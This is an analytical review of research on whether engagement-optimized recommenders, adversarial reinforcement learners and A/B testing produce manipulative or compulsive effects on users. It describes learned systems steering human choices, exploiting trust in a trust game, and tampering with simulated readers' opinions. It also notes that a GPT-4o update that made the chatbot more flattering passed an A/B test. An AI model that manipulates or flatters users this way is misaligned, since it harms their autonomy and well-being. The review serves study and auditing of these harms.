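The result can arise even without weak willpower. *Engagement Maximization* (2022) assumes a fully rational user who wants information to make decisions and can absorb it only at a limited rate. A provider that maximizes this user's attention leaves them no better off than if they had received no information, and with more extreme beliefs than if they had chosen the information themselves.

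In both models the user neither gains nor loses, because a user who foresees a loss stays away. People who misjudge themselves aren't protected in this way. In the numerical case above, someone who didn't notice that p had reached 0.9 would keep coming back for sessions averaging 11 items, at a net loss of 5 each time.

### Users who form habits

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, add the missing learner. Their simulated users learn as well, using two systems borrowed from computational neuroscience. A habit system repeats whatever has paid off before, and a planning system works out the consequences of an action in advance. The user acts on a weighted average of the two estimates of an action's value:

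Q = β × Q(planning) + (1 − β) × Q(habit)

A lower β means a more habit-driven user. At each step the user can pursue well-being, wait, or seek the quick reward of social media. A short visit can turn into a long one (with 50% probability in the example given), and long visits can have unpleasant after-effects.

Each recommender consists of two bandits. In the engagement maximizer, both bandits gain a point when the user accepts a recommendation and lose one when the user rejects it. In the alternative design, the second bandit gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. A "paired" version of this design updates both bandits after every interaction, so each learns from the other's results.

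Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and classified behaviour in stretches of 200 steps. Under the engagement maximizer, users who found most content highly addictive mostly became addicted, meaning they chose short-term rewards too often. Users who found most content non-addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of either kind settled into moderate use. The alternative design produced more moderate use, but many users eventually left, which few companies would accept. Slowing the engagement bandit's learning helped. Paired training worked better, substantially reducing addiction across the groups without reducing engagement, and it also worked with 16 kinds of content instead of 4. Livella and colleagues give no percentages for these differences.

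This experiment comes close to the selection test, because it keeps the users the same and changes what the recommender is rewarded for. Addiction became less common when the reward changed, so the engagement metric was partly responsible. The maximizer had no long-term plan to create a habit. Its bandits learned which content users accepted, and the users' own habit systems turned that exposure into addiction. It failed to hold users when the content was mostly harmless, which suggests that it could exploit addictive material but not make up for its absence.

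### How much the researchers built in

An obvious objection is that these results are circular. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarized partisans, but they had written a rule that opposing articles have this effect. Livella and colleagues had given the users who became addicted both addictive content and a habit system. As with any simulation, these results show little about real people.

The objection doesn't apply to what the learners did with those rules. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had no information that opinions could change, and it never observed them. From click counts alone, it learned a sequence that identifies a reader, then temporarily loses clicks in exchange for a later gain. It used this sequence only on readers whose opinions could be changed.

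*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defends this use of simplified worlds. It cites Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which resembles no real city but shows that a single preference among individual residents is enough to segregate a neighbourhood. Similarly, the tampering simulation shows that a reward for clicks, a long horizon and readers who can be influenced are enough to produce a manipulative policy.

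Winecoff and colleagues are much less confident about the details of such simulations. Of four studies of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content, two attributed the narrowing to the algorithms and two to users' own preferences and behaviour. The studies differed in too many ways for anyone to tell why they disagreed. When Winecoff's team tried to reproduce one of them, a difference of one line of code among hundreds reversed a main finding. When pairs of users were compared because the algorithm considered them similar, as in the original study, every recommender made users' behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender would. When the team paired users by their true preferences instead, some recommenders made their behaviour less alike.

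The tampering result is probably just as sensitive to the rule for how opinions move. Under Sparr's rule, a left-wing reader at −0.5 who sees a mildly right-wing article at 0.3 moves to the right. Kasirzadeh and Evans's tactic would then backfire unless the opposing articles were extreme, though a learner might still find a different way to tamper.

### Which assumptions have met real data

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rule on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization. They took the direction of the effect from that study but did not fit its size, and they call their version greatly simplified. Sparr had no real dataset and says the user model rests on assumptions. Livella and colleagues list their reliance on synthetic data as a limitation.

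*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reviews the evidence for three ways in which recommendations might change people. It finds strong support for mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them often, and for hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure or displeasure to fade as people get used to something. Operant conditioning, in which rewards shape behaviour, is linked less directly to recommender systems, so the assumption that recommendations can make users compulsive has weaker support than the assumption that they can change users at all. Even for mere exposure, much of the research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who couldn't read them.

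Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, went further and fitted a model of addiction to viewing records. One dataset covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million interactions, and the other covers 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou. In economics, a good is addictive if having consumed it in the past makes consuming more of it now more rewarding. Xu and colleagues express this as

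preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the time spent on the current video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a discounted total of earlier watching in the same session. The coefficient w measures the strength of addiction. It was positive in both datasets, and the pull of the videos grew for an average of 6.7 minutes in one and 4.9 in the other before fatigue set in. Records from the shopping site Taobao showed almost no such pattern.

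This analysis can't support the word "addiction." Xu and colleagues calculate preference by adding the predicted chance of a click to the fraction of the video watched, which measures engagement, not enjoyment. A positive w means people who have watched for a while engage more with the next video. That would also happen if they were enjoying themselves or if the recommendations improved during the session. The discounting also makes each successive video count a tenth as much as the one before, so T reflects little more than a single video.

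Xu and colleagues then trained a language model, AddictSim, to imitate viewers, using the fitted equation as the reward. Its average error in predicting a session's watch time on the first dataset was 2.03, against 6.84 for the untrained model and 2.28 for the best rival method. When they reordered the videos to give neglected categories more exposure, the simulated peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and w became negative. They did not test the new order on real viewers.

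They also did not train a recommender to maximize AddictSim's watch time. That would have combined simulated users fitted to data with a learner free to exploit them. They point out that companies could use the same mechanisms for growth, by scheduling videos to keep adult users coming back without burning them out.

A learner that exploited such users might not always push them towards worse content. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* models users who drift towards whatever a system recommends. It also reports an experiment on a large real video platform, where showing people less potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%.

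Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, tested whether people seek social media in the way addicts seek a drug. In their first experiment, 95 people chose whether to exert effort to earn time on TikTok or Netflix. They were about equally willing to work for either, though the evidence for equality was weak, and they liked TikTok less. The second experiment had 235 participants, including 122 who described themselves as addicted to TikTok. This group was not clearly more willing than the others to work for it. When the researchers made the app less rewarding by turning it grey and silent, the group also did not show the insensitivity to that change that marks a compulsive habit. These results count against the addicted users that Livella and colleagues simulated. They fit more easily with Kleinberg and colleagues'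 model, in which users need no addiction to keep watching things they don't much enjoy.

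## Can a learning system find reward schedules that steer real people?

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to steer simulated readers who followed rules invented by the researchers. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) instead trained a system on a model fitted to people's actual choices, then tested the learned tactics on new volunteers.

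They first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, on records of people doing a simple task for small payments, so that it could predict each person's next choice. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one against it. The second network, which they call the adversary, controls the rewards or images the player receives and scores points when the player behaves as the researchers specified. Finally, they used the trained adversary to run the task for volunteers recruited online.

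Training the adversary directly on people would have been impractical because it needed hundreds of thousands of steps. A platform with hundreds of millions of users might be able to train on them directly.

### Choices, slips and trust

In the first task, a volunteer picks the left or right square 100 times. Each pick brings a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary's goal is to get the volunteer to pick one particular square, the target, as often as possible. Before each pick, it decides which squares carry a reward, and the volunteer sees only the result for the square they choose. The adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't reward only the target.

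Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These volunteers picked the target 70% of the time on average, whereas one might expect 50% with equal rewards. The simulated player picked it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was somewhat less effective on people than on the model.

The second task tests self-control. People press the space bar when they see a common image and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary decides only when the rare images appear and gets no information about how the person is doing. After training on a model of 770 people, it caused 139 new volunteers to make 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare images came at random. It put more of the rare images late in the task, when people slip more often, but still spread them out. A burst of them at the end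 would probably have kept people alert.

The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and gives any share of them to a trustee. The researchers triple that share, and the trustee returns any amount. The adversary played the trustee after it was trained on a model of 232 people who had received random repayments. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. They trained another to equalize the two players' total earnings and tested it on 155 people.

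The money-maximizing version repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the equalizing version or a trustee that repaid at random. The equalizing version also used high repayments to encourage cautious investors, but later repaid roughly in proportion to what they invested. For example, if someone invests 10 units and they become 30, returning a third leaves both players with 20.

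These two trustees come close to meeting the selection test. They used the same learning algorithm, faced the same simulated investors, and differed only in their reward. Only the one trained to earn the most exploited the trust it had built.

### Is the learned schedule a variable reward?

To see how the adversary steered people in the choice task, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the fitted model. In one game, it began by rewarding the target square every time. Once the simulated player had settled there, the adversary started rewarding the target only some of the time and assigned the other square's compulsory rewards to trials when the player was unlikely to pick that square. When the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

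In another game, the simulated player tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square each time the player had just left it.

The adversary rewarded the target choice only some of the time, though nobody programmed it to. People usually mean this pattern when they compare apps to slot machines. One explanation is that the adversary had only 25 rewards to spread over 100 trials, so it could not reward the target every time, and thinning the rewards saved some for later with little effect on the player's choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show that unpredictability itself attracted anyone.

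Predictable rewards can work about as well. The choice task came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced for researchers who thought they could design a better schedule. Entrants also had to assign 25 rewards to each option. They could submit a fixed sequence, of which there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶, or a program that adjusted the rewards during play. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether "choice engineers", who optimize against a mathematical model of the player, would beat "choice architects", who rely on psychological rules of thumb.

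In the researchers' own simulations, optimized schedules beat a rule of thumb when the model of the player was right. The rule-of-thumb schedule, which put the target's rewards first and the other option's last, led a Q-learning player to choose the target 55% of the time. An optimized fixed schedule raised this to 64%, and a neural network that adjusted rewards during play raised it to 70%. When they trained the network on a different model of the player, it reached only 52%.

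The competition then tested the entries on 3,521 people, and a hand-written program called RaCaS won. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It rewards every second pick of the target at first, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before rewarding picks more often again. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target. Most of the other option's rewards coincide with a reward on the target or come at the very end. *Behind RaCaS*, an account of the design, traces the idea to colleagues who tried earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic.

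The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with 70% of the time against the learned adversary. The two results come from separate experiments, and the difference is too small to rank them. The RaCaS participants collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices most evenly collected 28.

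So steering people this strongly requires neither machine learning nor unpredictable rewards. The learned adversary is important evidence because it reached a similar result without anyone supplying psychological knowledge, but it needed data about people. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary trained on the human model against Q-learners, it achieved only 55.2%, and one trained on Q-learners achieved 58.1% against the human model. A recommender that learns to exploit simulated users could similarly fail on real ones.

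### Auditing a reward schedule

Volunteers in the choice task never see the rewards they missed, so they have little chance of noticing that the schedule is rigged. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a way to detect such rigging from records of behaviour. The researchers model people's choices with a recurrent network that has only four internal units, so they can map how its preferences change. They find its fixed points, the values at which a preference would settle if the same event kept happening.

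In the choice task, the event of interest is picking one particular option and getting nothing. Its fixed point, L*, rose from −0.24 under ordinary rewards to +1.11 under an adversary. If L is the log-odds of picking that option again, a person who kept getting nothing from it would lean slightly away from it under ordinary rewards (a 44% chance of picking it again) but towards it under the adversary (75%).

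The proposed audit fits the small network to each user's records, calculates this fixed point and flags users whose value falls outside the normal range. This requires records that usually only the company holds, and a comparison group whose rewards nobody has manipulated. A flag would not show whether a person or a learning system had devised the schedule.

A large shift in a fixed point doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour. George and colleagues report that the fixed point for the rare image in the self-control task moved from −2.81 to +1.32, but Dezfouli's adversary added only about two errors in 350 trials. A fixed point describes what would happen if the same image kept appearing, and the task is designed to show this image only rarely.

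George and colleagues also say they can predict who is susceptible before any manipulation starts, using each person's original fixed point (a correlation of −0.60). About 36% of people resisted, and they had been nearly indifferent at the start. The relationship's slope of −0.86 calls for some caution. If susceptibility was measured as the change from a person's starting value, the slope would be near −1 even if people's final values were unrelated to their starting values.

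### Spacing that benefits the user

A system can also learn to hold rewards back because people get bored. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, study a bandit whose users tire of an item when they see it repeatedly and recover when they don't. In the simplest version,

satiation now = k × (satiation one step ago + 1 if the item appeared then)

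enjoyment = b − λ × satiation

where b is the enjoyment of a fresh item, k is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, and λ is how much satiation spoils the experience. Take b = 3, k = 0.5 and λ = 3, and suppose that showing nothing is worth 0. A song played three times in a row gives 3, then 1.5, then 0.75, and its value keeps halving. Longer gaps have the following effect once the pattern has settled down:

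| Song plays | Enjoyment per play | Average enjoyment per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0 | 0 |
| Every second step | 2 | 1 |
| Every third step | 2.57 | 0.86 |
| Every fourth step | 2.8 | 0.7 |

A learner that maximized enjoyment would choose the second row. It would withhold a song the listener likes, and the listener would be better off for it.

Leqi and colleagues prove that the best policy for several equally good songs is to play them in rotation. A myopic learner also finds this policy, because the song that has rested longest is always the most enjoyable one to play next. But when one song is better than the rest, planning ahead can produce more total enjoyment. Suppose a favourite is worth 3.75 when fresh and an alternative is worth 3, with k = 0.5 and λ = 1. Over three steps, a myopic learner plays the favourite twice and then the alternative, for a total of 10. Playing the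 alternative second instead gives 3.75 + 3 + 3.5 = 10.25. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender also gave up immediate reward for a larger total, but here the user benefits.

Leqi and colleagues' algorithm shows each item repeatedly, estimates the rates of boredom and recovery from the responses, and then plans a sequence. The algorithm in *Recovering Bandits* (2019) also learns how long to wait before recommending a product again.

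An outsider who finds that an app spaces out its best material can't conclude that the app is exploiting anyone. Regular gaps that match the time people take to recover from boredom suggest an innocent explanation. Irregular gaps are only slightly more suspicious, because boredom varies from day to day and a system that adapts to it will produce uneven gaps.

### Systems rewarded only for continued use

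The researchers chose the behaviour each adversary had to produce, and they never chose staying longer. The volunteers had agreed to a fixed number of paid trials, so no adversary could have kept them playing past the end. The choice experiment shows that a learner can discover how to time rewards for a given purpose. For an engagement-maximizing system to do the same, timing would have to affect how long people stay, and the system would have to learn this from usage alone.

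There appears to be no published experiment in which a learner rewarded only for continued use settled on an unpredictable reward schedule, though a more thorough search might find one.

In theory, an engagement-maximizing system could have a reason to choose a random reward schedule. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) models a provider that cares only about how long a user stays, and a user who stays only to get information for a decision. If the user is more impatient than the provider, releasing the information at a random time can be better for both than releasing it at a fixed time. The information then arrives according to a Poisson process, in which the chance of its arriving in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the user has already waited.

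A simple example shows why randomness helps the provider. Suppose that waiting today is a burden of 1 to the user, and that waiting tomorrow feels half as burdensome and waiting the day after a quarter as burdensome. A guaranteed two-day wait is then a burden of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while an even chance of waiting one day or three is an average burden of (1 + 1.75)/2 = 1.375. The provider expects two days of use either way, but the gamble feels less burdensome to the user, who might therefore accept a longer average wait. This mechanism doesn't require addiction or a quirk of the brain, and by itself it doesn't make the user worse off. However, *Getting the Agent to Wait* derives the schedule mathematically, so it establishes that the provider has an incentive to use such a schedule, but not that any learning system would find one.

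*Bellman Meets Hawkes* (2022) includes a learning system, which the theory lacks. It uses reinforcement learning to decide when a question-and-answer site should award badges such as "Guru" to encourage users to contribute more, and it tests the method on a simulator fitted to two years of user records. The study comes close to answering the question, because the system controls the timing of rewards and aims to increase engagement. But the system can score higher by giving badges at regular, well-chosen moments, so a good score wouldn't show that it had discovered variable rewards.

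*BEP-IM*, a scheme for paying drivers whose vehicles collect data, grants bonuses on a variable-ratio schedule, in which the number of good contributions needed for a bonus varies unpredictably. Its designers chose that schedule for its effect on the drivers, so it does not show a learning system discovering the tactic without design intent.

An experiment could answer this question fairly directly. A learning system would control only the timing of rewards in an app that people could leave whenever they liked, and it would be trained only to increase return visits. If it settled on irregular timing, researchers could retrain it on what people later said about the time they had spent and see whether the irregularity disappeared.

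## Can A/B testing select compulsive features that nobody was looking for?

A product can pick up a compulsion tactic even if it contains no learning algorithm, because the company can do the learning itself by testing changes and keeping those that raise engagement. Suppose a video app's designers test four versions of the screen that appears when a video ends, each on a random 1% of users for two weeks. One version raises viewing time by 2%, so the company gives it to everybody, and the next month the designers test four variations on it. The new screen may suggest better videos or make it harder to notice how to exit, but the company can adopt it without asking why people watched more.

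Evolution works in a similar way, through variation and selection, and it produces features that nobody planned.

### How many changes get through

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities knew about product testing. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year. Booking.com runs over 25,000 and Microsoft about 100,000. Tests last from three days to three months, but most take two weeks or less. Companies often judge them by a single number, the overall evaluation criterion, which may combine several metrics.

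Most tested ideas fail to improve their target metric. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists published estimates of the success rate: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. The paper calls these ballpark figures, since firms count differently. Even so, a 10% success rate at Booking.com would mean about 2,500 successful changes a year.

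Some variants that win A/B tests have no real benefit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 variants are real improvements. With the usual statistical settings, the tests detect 80 of them but also pass about 22 of the 900 useless ones, so about 22% of the winners are false. Kohavi and colleagues also describe the winner's curse, in which the measured effects of the best-looking variants tend to exaggerate their real effects because chance has usually improved their results. The exaggeration is especially likely in small tests.

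### The selection arithmetic

A similar calculation shows how compulsion could get through. A test measures the lift, the difference in engagement between the new version and the old one. Suppose that

m = b + c + e

where m is the measured lift, b is the part due to real benefit, c is the part due to compulsion, and e is noise. Assume that the three parts are independent and that, across all the variants a team tries, each has a normal distribution with mean 0. The average variant then contains no compulsion, as one might expect from a team that isn't looking for any. A negative c means the change makes it easier to stop, as a clock in the corner of the screen might.

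The expected compulsion in a variant with lift m is

E(c | m) = m × Var(c) / [Var(b) + Var(c) + Var(e)]

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The expected benefit follows the same rule with Var(b) on top. For a variant with a measured lift of 3, and with compulsion's standard deviation fixed at 1, this gives:

| Standard deviation of benefit | Standard deviation of noise | Expected benefit | Expected compulsion | Expected noise |
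|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |

In the first row, a team with no interest in compulsion adds one unit of it each time it ships such a winner. Each winner becomes the baseline for the next test, so ten winners add ten units.

The second row could describe a mature product. Once designers have fixed the slow pages and confusing menus, their remaining ideas may differ little in how much they help people, so more of any large lift comes from compulsion. The opposite could happen if designers run out of effective compulsive features first.

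In the last two rows, the company tests on so many users that the noise disappears. This removes the winner's curse, but the ratio of compulsion to benefit stays the same, at 1 to 1 or 4 to 1. With a larger test, the company can be surer that people use the product more, but it still doesn't learn why.

These numbers are illustrative. There seem to be no published estimates of how much compulsion varies between the versions that real teams test. More compulsive versions may also be more beneficial, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of moreish items that are more valuable. Teams can also reject distasteful ideas before testing them, which reduces Var(c).

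### What Upworthy's headlines show

The best open records of A/B testing come from Upworthy, an American website that reached about 50 million people a month in 2014 and became notorious for clickbait. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains its 32,487 experiments, including a randomized trial for every article. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then test the most promising ones. Software showed different visitors different versions and counted the clicks.

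Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used 22,743 of these tests to study emotional language. After filtering, they kept 12,448 tests, which covered 53,699 headlines, about 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks. Each test compared headlines for the same story, so they could separate the effect of wording from the appeal of the news. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

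These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word added about 3 clicks per 10,000 views. An average headline got about 3,800 views and 52 clicks. Chance would typically move its click count by about 7, while a negative word would add about 1. Detecting such an effect reliably would take about 2.1 million views per headline, by Kohavi and colleagues' rule of thumb for sizing a test.

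An editor looking at one test therefore couldn't have seen that negativity helped. But if editors kept choosing the winners, they would choose negative headlines slightly more often over thousands of tests, even if nobody noticed the pattern. However, Robertson and colleagues did not show that this made Upworthy's output more negative, and positive words were still slightly more common than negative ones in the tested headlines (2.83% of words, against 2.62%).

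The archive also has a fault, which Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction*. A caching problem probably disrupted the random assignment of headlines between June 2013 and January 2014, and may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. The correction came out a year after the negativity study. The fault probably had little to do with which headlines contained negative words, so it seems more likely to have blurred the study's result than to have created it.

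### Did testing favour curiosity hooks?

Upworthy was best known for headlines that withheld information. One of its early successes was a video first captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". It got 17 million views under a new caption, which said that two lesbians had had a baby but only hinted at how the child had turned out.

Earlier experiments disagreed about whether curiosity-gap headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine results: three significantly negative, two positive and four unclear. They suspected the effect depended on how much a headline withheld, so they scored each headline's concreteness by averaging ratings of its words on a scale up to 5, where "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62. These scores correlated fairly well with people's ratings of whole headlines (0.61).

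They then compared 35,910 headlines in 8,977 tests. In 50.9% of the tests, the headlines were already so concrete that making them more concrete would be expected to reduce clicks. In 8.7%, they were so vague that making them more concrete would be expected to increase clicks. Between these ranges, concreteness made no significant difference.

Testing favoured withholding information, but only up to a point. In the published estimates, the turning point is at an average concreteness of about 2.9, and the average Upworthy test was at 3.08. An editor following the clicks would have made a typical headline slightly vaguer and then stopped. Even at the concrete end of the scale, where vagueness helped most, the model predicts a click rate of 1.17% for the vaguer of two headlines and 1.06% for the more concrete one. The visitors had also already come to a site famous for such headlines, and other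 people may have less patience with them.

The same process also favoured harmless traits. *Reading dies in complexity* used the archive as part of its evidence that online readers prefer simple writing, and few people would object to a test that selects clear headlines.

None of this establishes compulsion, because a click shows only that the headline worked. The archive contains no measure of whether readers were glad they had clicked. It does provide evidence from real users that simply counting clicks can meet the second of the three tests, the selection test.

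### If people write the variants

The curiosity gap in Upworthy's headlines was largely intentional from the start. People wrote the headlines, and publishers took the idea from psychology and used it deliberately, so it isn't an example of A/B testing selecting a feature that nobody was looking for.

A person can write a variant without intending the effect that makes it win. Suppose a designer adds a progress bar to help readers find their place in a long series, and it wins its test because people feel uneasy leaving the bar unfinished. The designer didn't intend that effect, and a report giving the lift and the margin of error wouldn't show why the bar won. Where nine ideas in ten fail, staff often misjudge what users will do, and they may also misjudge why the tenth idea worked. In 2025, an update that made the GPT-4o chatbot more flattering passed an A/B test before OpenAI withdrew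 it.

Outsiders usually need records, such as the company documents that juries have seen in lawsuits, to tell whether a team later learned why such a feature worked and kept it for that reason.

A/B testing can also be automated to the point where people choose little more than the metric. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) describes tests that split users into thousands of groups and repeat until the most effective interface emerges, without anyone having to assign the groups or even design the variations.

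According to Sigerson and colleagues, however, companies treat test results as one of several inputs to a decision and also weigh drawbacks and benefits that the metrics don't measure. Someone who notices that a winning screen hides the exit can still refuse to ship it.

### When two weeks is too short

Some changes win because the test ends before their harms appear. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied this problem at Google in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Showing more ads can raise revenue immediately, but people who repeatedly see poor ads may learn to ignore all ads, which the researchers call ads blindness. The opposite, ads sightedness, is a growing tendency to click. One way to detect such learning is to show the treatment and control groups the same ads after the test and check whether their click rates still differ.

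*Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind that account, found that the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked drove both effects. It used this relationship to predict long-term behaviour from short-test measures. These studies led Google to cut the advertising load on mobile searches by 50%. They concern clicks on advertisements rather than time spent, but they show that a company can mistake a temporary response for a lasting one.

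Facebook found something similar with notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that it filtered out irrelevant notifications in an experiment lasting more than a year. Time spent on the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. On Instagram, Meta (2022) sent only the notifications it expected to make the most difference to what people did, and cut the volume substantially with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that sends fewer but more varied notifications and gets higher engagement rates.

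*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two more reversals. For some users, Facebook applied fewer of the ranking rules that demote low-quality posts such as clickbait. YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-like.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher than in the control group after a year |
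| Facebook removes some quality rules | Views of posts are up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher than in the comparison group after three months |

In all three cases, a company that decided on early engagement alone would have chosen the version that people eventually used less. Bing found a similar pattern when it deliberately made its search results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches to finish the same task, which a team counting searches could have mistaken for enthusiasm. They then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

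Such reversals are probably uncommon. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction. Most experts at the 2026 workshop thought that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. But they also said that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that the tests companies choose to run for longer are not typical.

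A long A/B test catches features that eventually drive people away, but not compulsive ones that keep bringing them back. Pinterest, for example, spent over a year testing badging, which marks an app to show that something new is waiting. Badging raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. That is a success by the usual standard, but the number of daily users can't show whether people were pleased to return or just wanted to clear the badge.

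Longer tests may even favour some compulsion tactics. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect grows exponentially towards that eventual level, a two-week test captures only about 28% of it. A feature that slowly builds a habit would therefore look stronger in a long test than in a short one, so lengthening a test carries the same risk as lengthening a learner's horizon.

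### Control groups and guardrails

A holdout is a long-running control group of users who don't receive new features. Companies typically compare them with everyone else after 6 to 12 months. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that Facebook keeps a holdout to measure the combined effect of many experiments. The paper uses this group to study nine years of exposure to advertising.

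A holdout can reveal noise that individual tests miss. If a company ships ten winners like the one in the first row of the arithmetic table, their measured lifts add up to 30. The holdout comparison should show a lift of about 20, because the other 10 was noise. But it won't show that half of the 20 comes from compulsion unless the company measures something besides use.

Guardrail metrics, which are meant to help prevent this, protect only what they measure. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in their standard textbook on experiments, recommend guardrails "to protect key business goals". A limit on lost revenue or slower loading would not stop a compulsive feature that makes money and loads quickly.

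The obvious candidate is a satisfaction survey. However, most changes to ranking move satisfaction too little for tests to detect, as Cunningham and colleagues report, and an internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". The selection arithmetic shows why this matters. Take again the variant with a lift of 3 and all standard deviations at 1, and add a survey that measures benefit with some error. Suppose the survey shows no change:

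- With no error, expected benefit falls from 1 to 0 and expected compulsion rises from 1 to 1.5.
- With an error whose standard deviation is 1, expected benefit falls to 0.6 and expected compulsion rises to 1.2.
- With an error whose standard deviation is 5, expected benefit is 0.97 and expected compulsion is 1.01, almost exactly what the team would have estimated without a survey.

Asking users about single items may be more practical. Five of the seven platforms at the earlier workshop already surveyed people about individual posts or videos and trained models to predict the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The wording of the question also matters, because people rate almost everything 4 or 5 out of 5, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet.

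Holdouts would let surveys detect small harms that accumulate over many launches. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had its new ranking system with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. That is some evidence against a large effect, but the survey could easily have missed a small one because well-being depends on so much else.

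Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they want to spend on a service. This more specific question might work better in a holdout. If both groups wanted to spend the same amount of time, but only the group with the new features increasingly exceeded it, the company would have reason to suspect that its tests had been selecting for compulsion.

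## What have deployed recommender systems been shown to do to their users?

YouTube, Facebook and the Chinese video app Kuaishou have published accounts of learning systems that account for user behavior beyond the next click, which a system must do to discover a slow-acting compulsion tactic. The companies mostly reported how much more people used their products. Outside researchers have studied how ranked feeds affect people, usually without knowing how the company trained the ranking.

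### Which services have used long horizons

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) described a YouTube system that picked candidate videos from among millions. It used REINFORCE, which passed Krueger and colleagues' unit tests when its discount factor was 0. YouTube's engineers, however, credited each recommendation with what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours.

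The system learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, which can mislead a learner. Suppose the old recommender showed a video with a reward of 5 in 90% of cases and a video with a reward of 10 in the other 10%. The logs would contain 4.5 times as much total reward from the first video as from the second, and a naive learner would recommend the worse video 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each reward by the estimated probability that the old systems would have shown that video. In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most commonly suggested videos. A learner with this correction can find options that earlier systems rarely tried, which could include manipulative ones.

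But the correction covered only the current recommendation. To keep the estimates stable, Chen and colleagues ignored how the new policy would change later recommendations. The learner therefore estimated each video's value as if the old systems would choose everything after it. This makes it harder for the learner to find a plan whose steps pay off only in combination, like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender found, though it could still build such a plan gradually through repeated retraining. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several later steps.

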